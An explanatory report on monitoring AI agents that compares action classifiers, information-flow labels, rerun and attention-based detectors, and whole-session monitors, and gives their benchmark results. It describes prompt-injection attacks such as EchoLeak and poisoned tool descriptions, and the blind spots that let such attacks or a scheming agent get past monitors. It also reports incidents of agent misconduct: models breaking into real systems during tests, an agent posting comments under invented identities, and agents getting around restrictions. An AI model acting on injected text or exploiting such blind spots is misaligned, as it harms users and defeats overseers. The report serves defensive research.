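Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) also raises the question of when any monitor of this kind should block a risky change. An agent may write the change an hour before anyone runs or publishes it. Blocking it at the writing stage will stop a lot of work that would never have caused harm, but waiting until it runs gives the monitor fewer chances to catch it.

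Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded when the models ran without the classifier, so the test can hardly show what the classifier adds. Trajectory Labs had also developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and attackers who adapt to the current system may do better. Willison (2026) wanted more independent confirmation and reports that later in August the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack that got past the classifier.

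### Requests that leave the target unclear

An independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026), found much worse results. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, consists of 128 requests in which the goal is clear but the target or the acceptable risk is not. While attempting these requests, the agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority.

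The requests covered cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old build files. According to *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the study, a Claude Opus model labelled each action as authorised or not, and people checked its labels. The summary reports 142 unauthorised actions, 115 of which auto mode let through.

One cause was that file edits inside the project folder, which made up 93 of the 253 actions, never reached the classifier. Anthropic had exempted them because it assumed that dangerous actions mostly go through the shell. The published rates imply that these edits account for 51 of the 115 misses. Auto mode did worst when the task was to delete old build files, where it missed 92.9%. The usual command-line tool was often unavailable, so the agent instead edited the files that record the system's state, with much the same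 effect.

The exemption explains less than half of the misses. Of the 160 actions the classifier did evaluate, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. The overall miss rate was higher when an action affected a single object (94.4%) than when it affected a broader selection (77.6%).

These figures are so far from Anthropic's 17% mainly because the two tests contain different cases. Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work and had already struck somebody as wrong, so many of them were probably blatant. Ji and colleagues made their requests deliberately ambiguous, so in almost every case the classifier had to decide whether the user's words covered the particular target, which is the judgement it finds hardest. Their result also depends on where they drew the line in those requests. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to the different workload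 and do not think the two results contradict each other.

Neither figure is a miss rate for everyday use. That rate should be closer to the second figure when an operator's users write "cancel my job", and lower when they name the job. Anthropic has changed the classifier since April, but edits inside the project folder are still exempt.

### When the command looks the same either way

Some harmful actions would be hard to catch even if the user's request were clear. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile the program, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. This command deletes whatever the project's Makefile specifies, which could be only the build files or could include the source code.

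Auto mode can inspect a script the agent wrote earlier in the session, because the text is in a tool call, but it does not receive the text of a script that was already in the project. Wu and colleagues tested this with 102 tasks in which a tool in the project secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With auto mode on, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so Anthropic's own model might have done somewhat better or worse.

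When Wu and colleagues used a stricter classifier, a model that judged each command from the full dialogue, harm fell to 17.6% of the dangerous tasks, but the model also blocked 61.8% of the safe versions of those tasks. Their system, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated copy of the project, then gives the approving model a short list of what happened, such as which files changed and which connections the command attempted. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the copy to its earlier state. Caper reduced harm to 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and blocked only 1.0% of the safe versions.

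Caper depends on being able to undo changes to files in a container. A sent email can't be undone, so a trial run of the refund agent's email tool would need a fake mail server. The trial would also reveal little, since the tool call already contains the recipient and the body.

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, looked at how much a monitor would allow beyond what a task needs, even if the agent never tries it. They took 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that covers banking, travel, Slack messages and office work. For each task they generated tool calls it did not need and recorded which ones a monitor would have allowed. Their score is

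$$\mathrm{OPL} = \frac{\sum_{c} w(c)\,\mathbf{1}[c \text{ allowed}]}{\sum_{c} w(c)}$$

where $c$ runs over the unneeded calls and $w(c)$ is a weight for harm, from 1 for a private read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects other people or money. The term $\mathbf{1}[c \text{ allowed}]$ is 1 if the monitor allows the call and 0 otherwise.

Auto mode scored 30%, compared with between 8% and 13% for four other systems. A plain list of the tools each task needs, with no limits on arguments, scored 36%. Auto mode would also have allowed the calls needed for 74 of 581 injection attacks. It reduced the share of tasks that agents completed by only 3.4 percentage points, while one of the stricter systems reduced it by 35 points or more. But Progent, a system that writes a list of permitted calls for each task and updates it as the work goes on, scored about 10% and in one configuration did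 not reduce task completion.

The difference is probably because Auto mode blocks an action if it looks dangerous and the user did not ask for it, while Progent permits only what the task seems to require. A harmless-looking call that the task doesn't need can therefore pass Auto mode. Auto mode is also at a disadvantage on banking tasks because its default rules concern software development.

Sharma and colleagues had to make the agent propose each unneeded call, and they did this through the system prompt, which holds the operator's instructions. When they put the same instruction in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call. The method should work this way, because the user's words authorise an action. But this also makes it unsafe for an operator to paste outside text into that message. If the refund agent's software put the week's tickets there, any customer who had written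 one could give the agent orders.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit only certain files and has no network access. Its actions inside the sandbox run without review. When it needs to go outside, for instance to download something, it has to ask for permission, and in Auto-review mode a second agent answers in place of the user.

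In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After four of the seven denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

The reviewer receives more than auto mode's classifier does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, it usually gets the user's messages, the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up, as long as it changes nothing. This access lets it check where a job name or an address came from, but also exposes it to injected text and the agent's justifications. OpenAI's staff found cases in which someone could mislead the reviewer into approving a command.

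On synthetic cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overreaching actions. It also denied 99.3% of injection attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. That rate fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and tampering with data, though OpenAI considers many of the additional misses too minor to matter. The 90.3% figure is not comparable with Anthropic's results on real overreach, because synthetic cases tend to be clearer.

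In the Trajectory Labs test, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. The reviewer helped here, but a classifier could do little for the Claude models because almost no attacks succeeded against them without one. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these figures, so they may be out of date.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not protect against a model that schemes. Such a model could make its requests look innocent, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where actions go unreviewed. Auto mode has the same weakness for any action it exempts from review.

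### Cases B, C and D

In case B, the refund agent sends the customer list to an outsider. The user's message names only Dana, and the tool call contains a different address, so a classifier like auto mode's would probably block the email without reading the ticket that caused it. It would allow the quarterly breakdown for the tax adviser, because the user names both the adviser and the data.

The check becomes much weaker if the user asks the agent to reply to everyone who sent a ticket. The correct addresses are then in the tickets, which the classifier does not receive, so it cannot distinguish a customer's address from one that an attacker planted in a ticket.

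Case C, in which Dana receives customer rows, is harder because the user did authorise an email to Dana. Since version 2.1.198, auto mode has had a rule that blocks messages containing sensitive details the user did not authorise for that recipient. The rows are in the body of the email, so the classifier can read them. But it could easily repeat its typical mistake and treat a request for a summary of refunds as permission to send the names and addresses of the people who got them.

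The operator can make this judgement easier by adding the line "put no customer rows in the email" to the standing instructions, so the classifier doesn't have to infer what the user would have wanted. A user could state the same limit in conversation, and auto mode would enforce it, but the limit can disappear when the software shortens a long session. The operator could also label every result from the customer list as containing personal data.

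In case D, where the agent emails a false summary, the classifier would allow the email because the user asked for a summary to be sent to Dana. The classifier doesn't see the tickets, so it can't check whether the summary is accurate. OpenAI's reviewer might have the tickets in its transcript, but its policy covers leaks, stolen credentials, weakened security and destruction, not misleading summaries.

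Some companies have a person approve an agent's messages before they are sent. Vorwerck describes a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, who set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages on his behalf. This would be practical for the refund agent, which sends one email per session. A reviewer would probably notice the outsider in case B and might notice the home addresses in case C. To catch case D, the reviewer would also have to read the tickets, which is the work the agent was given to do.

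## Tracing what prompted an action and where its data goes

In the refund task, customers' addresses and an attacker's address can both come from the tickets. Auto mode's classifier doesn't receive tool results, so it can't determine whether an email is going to a customer or the attacker. Knowing which text caused the call and what data it sends out would help, but the call alone doesn't show either. A monitor has to follow text through the session, from where the agent read it to where it ends up.

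### A leak made of ordinary steps

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. The attacker sends an employee an email that reads like a normal business request but contains instructions for Copilot. Later, the employee asks Copilot about something sensitive. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, follows the instructions, and writes confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's app loads the image automatically, which sends the details to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

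Copilot had permission to read the mail and the documents and to write an answer, and apps routinely load images. The attack got past Microsoft's filters for injected instructions and outside links, and its limit on which sites the app could contact. The security company Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The paper also describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research. In that attack, the stolen data left from the provider's own servers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of it in its endpoint records.

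These filters looked for suspicious wording, links and sites. The answer was harmful because an outsider's text had shaped it and because it carried internal documents to an outside address. A monitor with access to both facts could have stopped the leak however the attacker had phrased the email.

### Labels on everything the agent reads

Information-flow control tracks data by attaching labels to it, an approach that goes back to work Denning published in 1976. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to agents. A confidentiality label lists who may read a piece of data, and an integrity label records whether the data is trusted or an outsider could have written it.

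When the agent combines two pieces of data $x$ and $y$ into a new piece $z$, the labels combine too:

$$R_z = R_x \cap R_y, \qquad I_z = \begin{cases} \text{trusted} & \text{if } I_x \text{ and } I_y \text{ are both trusted} \\ \text{untrusted} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $R$ is the set of permitted readers and $I$ is the integrity label. Only people who may read both sources may read the result, and one untrusted source makes the result untrusted. Any part of a language model's input can influence its output, so by default the output gets the combined label of all the text the model has read so far.

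A call may send confidential data only if every recipient is in $R$. Suppose the user is the support manager. The manager and Dana may both read tickets, but only the manager may read the customer list.

| Case | What the agent has read | Permitted readers | Recipient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (legitimate) | Tickets | Manager, Dana | Dana | Allowed |
| B | Tickets and customer list | Manager | Outsider | Blocked |
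| C (customer rows in the email) | Tickets and customer list | Manager | Dana | Blocked |

In case A, the session starts with the user's request, which places no limits on readers. Reading the tickets limits the readers to the manager and Dana, so the agent may send the summary to Dana. In cases B and C, reading the customer list reduces the readers to $\{\text{manager}, \text{Dana}\} \cap \{\text{manager}\} = \{\text{manager}\}$, and the agent can no longer email anyone else. Because the label doesn't depend on what the email looks like, this catches case C, which is hard to detect with most other methods.

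The rule also blocks a legitimate session in which the agent checks which refunds went to business accounts and then writes to Dana. The operator can fix this by labelling each field separately, as Costa and colleagues' design allows. Dana may read account types but not home addresses, so she remains a permitted reader after a lookup that returns only account types. Somebody has to decide who may read each field, but the written statement of the agent's authority should already specify this.

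Integrity labels support a different rule, under which the agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted text influenced the decision. On its own, this rule would block even case A, because strangers write the tickets. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows a call that sends data if it satisfies either rule. Case A passes because Dana is a permitted reader. The quarterly breakdown for the tax adviser can pass because the user named the adviser, provided the agent decides to send it before any untrusted text can influence the decision.

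### CaMeL

That proviso is hard to meet when one model both reads the tickets and decides what to do. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the work between two models, an idea of Willison's. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program. For the refund task it might be:

```
tickets = read_tickets("this week")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these refunds", tickets)
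send_email("Dana", summary)
```

The quarantined model reads the tickets but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) calls these the value's sources and readers. Before each tool call, the software checks these labels against the operator's rules. A line planted in a ticket can affect the summary, but it can't add a second email, because the program was finished before any ticket was opened.

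CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark while completing a comparable number of tasks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). Kolluri and colleagues, however, report that designs of this kind have reduced task completion by up to 30%. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that CaMeL changes how an agent is built, not how it is monitored. An operator who has only a finished agent's logs therefore can't add it.

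The protection can also fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent queried a database that contained a planted instruction. The main agent had the results summarised and included the summary in its request to the third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treated the whole request, including the planted instruction, as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Auto mode's checks on subagents guard against the same problem.

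Peters-Gill and colleagues' multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so that the labels are kept when one agent hands over to another. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeLs and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The benchmark's attacks therefore rarely exploited the loss of labels between separate CaMeLs, but an attacker who knew about it could. Multi-CaMeL completes fewer tasks, though the drop is modest for the strongest models.

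### FIDES and its cost in completed tasks

An agent can't fully plan many tasks in advance. If a user asks it to check some emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar, the next step depends on what the emails contain. Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses one call at a time, but hides risky results from the model. If a tool returns data with a stricter label than the session has so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name, which the model can pass to another tool or to a quarantined model.

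The model can also read the variable's contents, and the session then takes on the stricter label. A less restrictive option is to have the quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether any email asks for a meeting. An attacker could still influence the answer, but one bit is too little to carry an instruction, so the operator may decide to accept it.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, and none succeeded against FIDES with its rules switched on. Two choices helped produce this result. The researchers marked every field that the benchmark's attacks target as untrusted, whereas a real operator has to guess where attackers will write. They also excluded some attacks that AgentDojo's automatic scoring had counted as successes, including ones that change the text of an answer without changing the agent's actions.

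The rules were expensive in completed tasks, even when nobody was attacking:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Over all 97 tasks, the unprotected agent therefore completed about 82% and FIDES about 52%. Some failures were GPT-4o's mistakes, such as confusing variable names, and OpenAI's o1 did better. Other failures were intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the integrity rule forbids.

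Kolluri and colleagues think this comparison is unfair to FIDES, because in practice an unprotected agent has to ask a person before every consequential action. They counted the tasks that agents completed without approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the unprotected agent completed 24.3% and FIDES completed 50.1%.

Their own system, Prudentia, completed 59.1%. It builds on FIDES but tells the model about the labels and rules so that the model can plan around them. It can also ask the user to vouch for a document once. If an email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email instead of ten separate actions. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 over the whole benchmark) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). Users should also answer more carefully when they get fewer requests, because Claude Code's users readily approve repeated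 ones. But if an attacker has planted an eleventh job in the email and the user doesn't notice it, vouching for the email authorises that job too.

FIDES has two gaps that matter for cases like EchoLeak. Its default rules treat an answer to the user as harmless, but in EchoLeak the data left through Copilot's answer. *SPA* (2026) closes this gap by checking each item before displaying it. FIDES also tracks only data that moves directly. If an agent emails a supplier only when a confidential budget exceeds some limit, the email reveals something about the budget even if its text is harmless. SPA adds the condition's label to every step that depends on it, which protects the budget but restricts the agent even more.

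### Rerunning the session without the request

Labels record what could have influenced a call, but other methods try to measure what actually influenced it. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the agent would have made the same call without a request from the user.

Before each of the agent's actions, MELON runs the model a second time. It keeps everything the tools have returned but replaces the user's request with a neutral one, for example to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. It stores all tool calls from these masked runs. MELON then turns each call into an embedding $\phi$ and raises an alert if the agent's proposed call $c$ closely resembles a stored call $h$:

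$$\frac{\phi(c)\cdot\phi(h)}{|\phi(c)|\,|\phi(h)|} > 0.8$$

In the refund task, only the manager's request mentions Dana, so the masked run has no reason to write to Dana. If a ticket tells the agent to send the customer list to an outsider, the masked run will probably send it too. The two calls then match, so MELON stops the agent before the email goes out. MELON stores the masked run's calls because the real agent may finish the summary first and follow the planted instruction several steps later.

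On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, MELON cut the success rate of the strongest of four attacks from 51.03% to 0.95%. It also reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, from 80.41% to 68.04%. Repeating the user's request after each tool result raised that share to 76.29%, with little change in security. MELON needs no access to the model's internals, so it works with commercial models, but it roughly doubles the cost of running them.

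Zhu and colleagues also derive a limit on errors for a version that uses $n$ different neutral requests and averages their similarity scores:

$$P(\text{false alarm}) \leq e^{-2n(\theta-\mu_B)^2}$$

where $\theta$ is the alarm threshold and $\mu_B$ the average score for legitimate actions. With $\theta = 0.5$, $\mu_B = 0.3$ and $n = 100$, this gives about 0.0003. The guarantee is weaker than it looks, because the inequality assumes that the runs err independently. All of them use the same model and the same documents, so one confusing ticket could mislead most of them. A hundred extra runs per action would also be far too expensive for most operators.

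### Tracing a decision through attention

FIDES and CaMeL both assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy. This assumption is risky when an agent loads tools from many suppliers, since the model reads every description before it chooses a tool. A malicious supplier can write in the description of a harmless-looking tool that the agent must first read the user's private keys. The agent may then read them with a legitimate file reader and never call the malicious tool.

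MindGuard, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MindGuard*, looks for this inside the model. It uses attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier words as it produces the next one. MindGuard first filters out words that attract attention regardless of the task. It then adds up the squared attention values between each source, such as the request or a tool description, and the proposed call. If $w_s$ is the total for a tool the agent is not calling, $w_u$ the total for the user's request and $w_c$ the total for the tool it is calling, the score is

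$$\alpha_s = \frac{w_s}{w_u + w_c}$$

A high score shows which unused tool had an unusually strong influence on the call. Suppose the description of an unused tool gets a total of 0.4, the request 0.1 and the file reader 0.3. The unused tool then scores 1.0. If its total were 0.02, it would score 0.05.

Across several open models, MindGuard's average precision over all thresholds was between 94% and 99% when the legitimate calls came from sessions without any poisoned description, and between 82% and 98% when a poisoned description was present but the model had ignored it. When MindGuard correctly detected an attack, it named the right tool at least 95% of the time, and it took less than a second. It needs the model's attention values, so the model's provider or a company that runs an open model itself could use it, but customers of commercial models generally don't get those values.

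The score also covers only tool descriptions, so it misses an injected line in a refund ticket, which arrives in a tool's result. Heavy dependence on tool results wouldn't by itself indicate an injection, because a legitimate summary must also depend heavily on them.

### Influence is not authority

That problem affects every method that looks for causes. If a user asks an agent to pay Alice and the agent looks up Alice's account number, the number has to influence the payment. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) constructs 24 cases of this kind, varying only whether the needed value comes from the user or from a legitimate tool. It scores the actions with a reconstruction of *CausalArmor* (2026), which removes one piece of text at a time to measure how much the action depends on it.

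In all 24 cases, the same authorised action looked more like an attack when the value came from a tool. Replacing the authorised recipient, Alice, with an unauthorised one also raised suspicion, but by less on average. A threshold that avoided every false alarm missed most of the unauthorised actions.

*AttriGuard* (2026) refines MELON's idea. Its rerun is meant to keep the facts in the tool results, such as Alice's account number, while weakening the influence of any instructions, such as an order to pay someone else. But in Ahad and colleagues' test it blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The test cases were built to be difficult, so these rates don't predict everyday performance, but they do show that an operator should test such a monitor on tasks where the agent has to look things up.

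Some legitimate tasks go further and ask the agent to follow instructions it finds. MELON falsely flagged nine of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, and in all nine the user had told the agent to do something like work through an online to-do list. Zhu and colleagues argue that these tasks pose real security risks and that flagging them was not an error. Their argument is reasonable as a warning, but the user did authorise the work.

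*AgentWatcher* (2026) tries to separate the two with written rules for a monitor model. One rule treats content as harmless if it comes from a source the user named, such as an email from Alice. This would be dangerous for the refund agent because the manager named the tickets, so the monitor could treat an attacker's line in one of them as harmless.

### When labels spread too far

Label-based methods have a different weakness, known as label creep. Each document the agent opens can shrink the set of people allowed to read its output, and the set never grows again unless someone deliberately relaxes the restriction. For example, once an agent reads something that only the manager may see, it can't write to anyone else, even about unrelated matters.

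Dividing work among several agents reduces the spread of labels, because each agent keeps its own. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated tasks of 20 tool calls. Labels spread less when there were more agents, when agents could communicate directly instead of through a coordinator, and when a few agents handled all the sensitive tools. With five agents and four sensitive calls, the share of calls exposed to the sensitive label was about five percentage points higher when everything went through one coordinator than in the best possible arrangement. But direct links give the operator more connections to monitor, and no arrangement stopped the spread. The simulation used no language models, so the size of the effect in real work is unknown.

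The alternative is to work out which inputs ended up in a call and drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* (2026) removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels this way on an agent built on Qwen3-8B, with misses in 3.9% of sessions. This is an improvement, but half of the unnecessary labels remain, and a rule that previously held without exception now depends on an estimate.

Such estimates are hard because models rewrite what they read. Simple text matching, which Zavrak used to link one call's output to another's arguments, would find a home address that the agent copied into an email but miss "the customer in the blue house opposite the station". A cautious label would still cover that description, since it applies to everything the agent wrote after reading the address. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, which looks for rewritten content and for indirect influence on the agent's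 decisions. On a benchmark of 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint's F1 score was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES, but the researchers built the benchmark around the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint handles. NeuroTaint also works only after the session, so it can help an investigator but can't stop an email from being sent.

### Misaligned models and false summaries

A misaligned model can misuse its tools without an injected instruction. If the refund agent emails the customer list to an outsider on its own, nothing in the tickets would make MELON's masked run do the same. The calls don't match, so MELON attributes the email to the user's request. MindGuard would find no poisoned description that led to the email.

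Rules about where data may go can still work, because they don't depend on the agent's reasons. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) puts these rules in code outside the agent. The code tracks which protected records a session has touched and checks each destination, and the agent can't switch it off, however it has understood its task. But the design relies on a separate model to judge whether a proposed output reveals a protected record, and that model can make mistakes.

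FIDES, CaMeL and Prudentia all assume that the planning model is trustworthy. Suppose a call may pass if either its recipients are cleared or no untrusted text influenced the decision to make it. A misaligned model could then leave the tickets unopened in a variable, fetch the customer list and email it to anyone, and the call would pass because no untrusted text influenced the decision. The rule would also let an overreaching agent send customer rows to Dana. An operator worried about either risk should always require cleared recipients for the customer list, and add the tax adviser to the permitted readers for the quarterly task.

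Case D breaks none of these rules. The agent reads tickets that Dana is allowed to read and sends her a false summary of them. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a planted instruction makes an agent report an invoice for $500 as $50 and changes nothing else. Of the 66 attacks that got past MELON in one analysis, 73% did their harm through the agent's text rather than through a tool call.

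Costa and colleagues mention that an operator could require both the decision to send a message and the message's content to be trusted. This would stop a false summary that a seller had planted in a ticket, but it would also stop every accurate summary, because the refund agent summarises only text that strangers wrote.

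## Having another model read the whole session

Data-flow rules don't catch a false summary because they never compare it with the tickets. A second language model can make that comparison if it receives everything the agent read and wrote. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one frontier AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them.

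### What only the whole session shows

Some steps are harmful only in combination. In the AI Security Institute's incident, an agent used invented identities to make support for its code look independent. The supportive comments were deceptive only because the same agent had written the code. A monitor that looked at one comment would have no reason to flag it, since comments in favour of a proposed change are routine.

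The refund agent could do something similar. Suppose this week's tickets come from 40 customers, and the agent looks up the account types of 400. Each lookup is within its authority as long as it helps with a ticket. A monitor needs to see both the tickets and the lookups to find that 360 of the lookups had nothing to do with the task.

A session can also contain the agent's reasons for its actions. If the agent puts a customer's home address in the email to Dana, it might say in its reasoning trace that Dana will need the address to send a replacement, which points to overreach. If the agent instead cites a request for the address in a ticket, the support team should look for an injection. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that in its tests of GPT-5, an AI review of the model's reasoning detected many cases of cheating.

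The agent's beliefs may also change during a session. In three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Their instructions had described the environment as simulated, but the models later came across evidence that they were on the real internet. Anthropic's preliminary view, given in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), is that the models may have interpreted this evidence in a way that let them keep their original belief. An investigator needs to see both the early instruction and the later evidence to consider that explanation.

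Finally, a monitor can compare what the agent wrote with what it read. It can find a summary that contradicts the tickets, or a coding agent's claim that a test passed after the tool returned an error.

Auto mode's classifier did worse on overreach when Anthropic gave it the agent's prose and the tool results. A whole-session monitor receives both, so the agent's excuses may mislead it, and an attacker can plant text in a ticket that addresses the monitor as well as the agent. One precaution is to run two monitors, one with the full session and one with only the user's messages and the tool calls. If only the second raises an alarm, a reviewer should check whether the agent's prose or a tool result misled the first.

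### From the session to a human reviewer

Along with the session, the monitor needs the written statement of what the agent is authorised to do. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its models with reduced safeguards to monitor the models' thinking, actions and network activity continuously, and to give the monitor the scope of the exercise.

An operator could instruct the refund agent's monitor to work through the session like this:

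1. List what the user and the operator authorised, quoting their own words.
2. List every action that sent data out or that nobody can undo, and match each one with the words that authorised it.
3. Look for actions that exceed the task in combination, such as lookups of customers who sent no ticket.
4. Compare the email with the tickets, including any numbers.
5. Look in the reasoning trace for reasons that conflict with the user's request.
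6. Give a severity, a degree of confidence and the passages that support them.

Severity and confidence should be separate scores, because a single score can't distinguish a likely minor problem from a serious one that is only possible. The quoted passages let a person check the alert without reading the whole session, and they make a correct alert harder to dismiss. With a related Anthropic system, which checks the tasks the company trains models on, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct alerts as false positives, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

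The operator also has to decide what each severity means in practice. For the refund agent, the levels might be:

| Severity | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The agent looks up a customer who sent no ticket but does nothing with the result | Count such cases each week |
| Moderate | The email to Dana contains customer rows | A person reads the session the same day |
| High | The agent tries to send the customer list to an outsider, or hides what it did | Stop the session and alert a person at once |

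Many whole-session monitors run only after the session has ended. This is enough to find a pattern of overreach, but in case B, where the customer list goes to an outsider, the email would already be gone. The monitor could instead read the session so far after every step, but this gets expensive. If a session has $n$ steps and each adds $k$ tokens of text, the monitor has to read

$$k + 2k + \dots + nk = \frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

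tokens in total, compared with $nk$ for a single reading at the end. For a session of 50 steps, that is about 25 times as much, although reusing earlier processing would reduce the cost. The refund agent sends one email per session, so a single reading just before the email goes out would be enough, and a summary can usually wait a minute.

Both organisations behind the summer's test incidents have moved towards faster checks. Anthropic built a classifier for its test environments that looks for escape attempts or unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it can run, ends the task and alerts a person. The UK AI Security Institute now has the real-time monitoring it promised after its incident, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

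When there are too many sessions to read in full, a filter that uses little compute can choose which ones the monitor model reads. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company looked for further break-ins. It had found the three July incidents by scanning about 141,000 sessions, but the agent that helped search for relevant sessions had missed a set with internet access. Staff discovered this set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident.

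Anthropic then searched about 481 million sessions. A simple scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million sessions (1.9%) that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring about break-ins over the internet. But the scan might have missed a false summary emailed to a colleague, so operators need a filter that matches the kind of misuse they are looking for.

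AI control researchers propose assuming that the model may be working against its overseers, and using the limited trusted review available on the most suspicious sessions.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

The largest published example comes from OpenAI, which described in March 2026 how it monitors the coding agents its employees use. The monitor at that time was GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to reason as long as possible. It received everything the agent had read and done, including tool calls and reasoning traces. People reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes.

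The system covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. Most of the rest came from unusual or local setups that OpenAI had not yet connected. The uncovered traffic is therefore not a random sample, and the unusual setups may also lack other safeguards.

Over five months, the monitor read tens of millions of sessions. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity. Many of the alerts came from employees deliberately testing the system. There was at most one moderate alert per 10,000 sessions, few enough for people to look at each one.

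The real cases included agents that tried to upload files to the public internet and agents that called other copies of themselves to get around a restriction. OpenAI concluded that its models can be too quick to work around restrictions when pursuing a user's goal. It had found no real case of sabotage or scheming, so most of what it describes is overreach.

In one case that was harder to interpret, an automated loop had asked an agent for the time hundreds of times. The agent began to answer with text that imitated a user's orders, including one to delete a folder of login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt at prompt injection. Some readers disagreed and thought the model was trying to make the questions stop. A monitor that received only the last message would probably have reported an attack. The full session makes confusion plausible but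 doesn't prove it.

None of these figures measures the miss rate. The alerts count only what the monitor noticed, and nobody knows how many harmful sessions there were. Suppose there were $h$ seriously harmful sessions, and the monitor missed each one independently with probability $m$. The chance of no alert at the highest severity is then

$$P(\text{no alert}) = m^h$$

If there were three sessions of misuse and the monitor had a miss rate of 20%, the chance of it missing all three would be 0.8%, so a lack of alerts would be good evidence that there weren't three. But if the agents had hidden their purpose well enough to raise the miss rate to 90%, that chance would be 73%. A lack of alerts is therefore reassuring only if we already know that the monitor would catch such sessions.

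OpenAI compared the monitor's alerts with the cases employees had reported on their own. The monitor had flagged all of those cases and others. This check is useful, but employees mostly report what is easy to notice. If an agent had quietly weakened a piece of code, both the employee and the monitor could have missed it.

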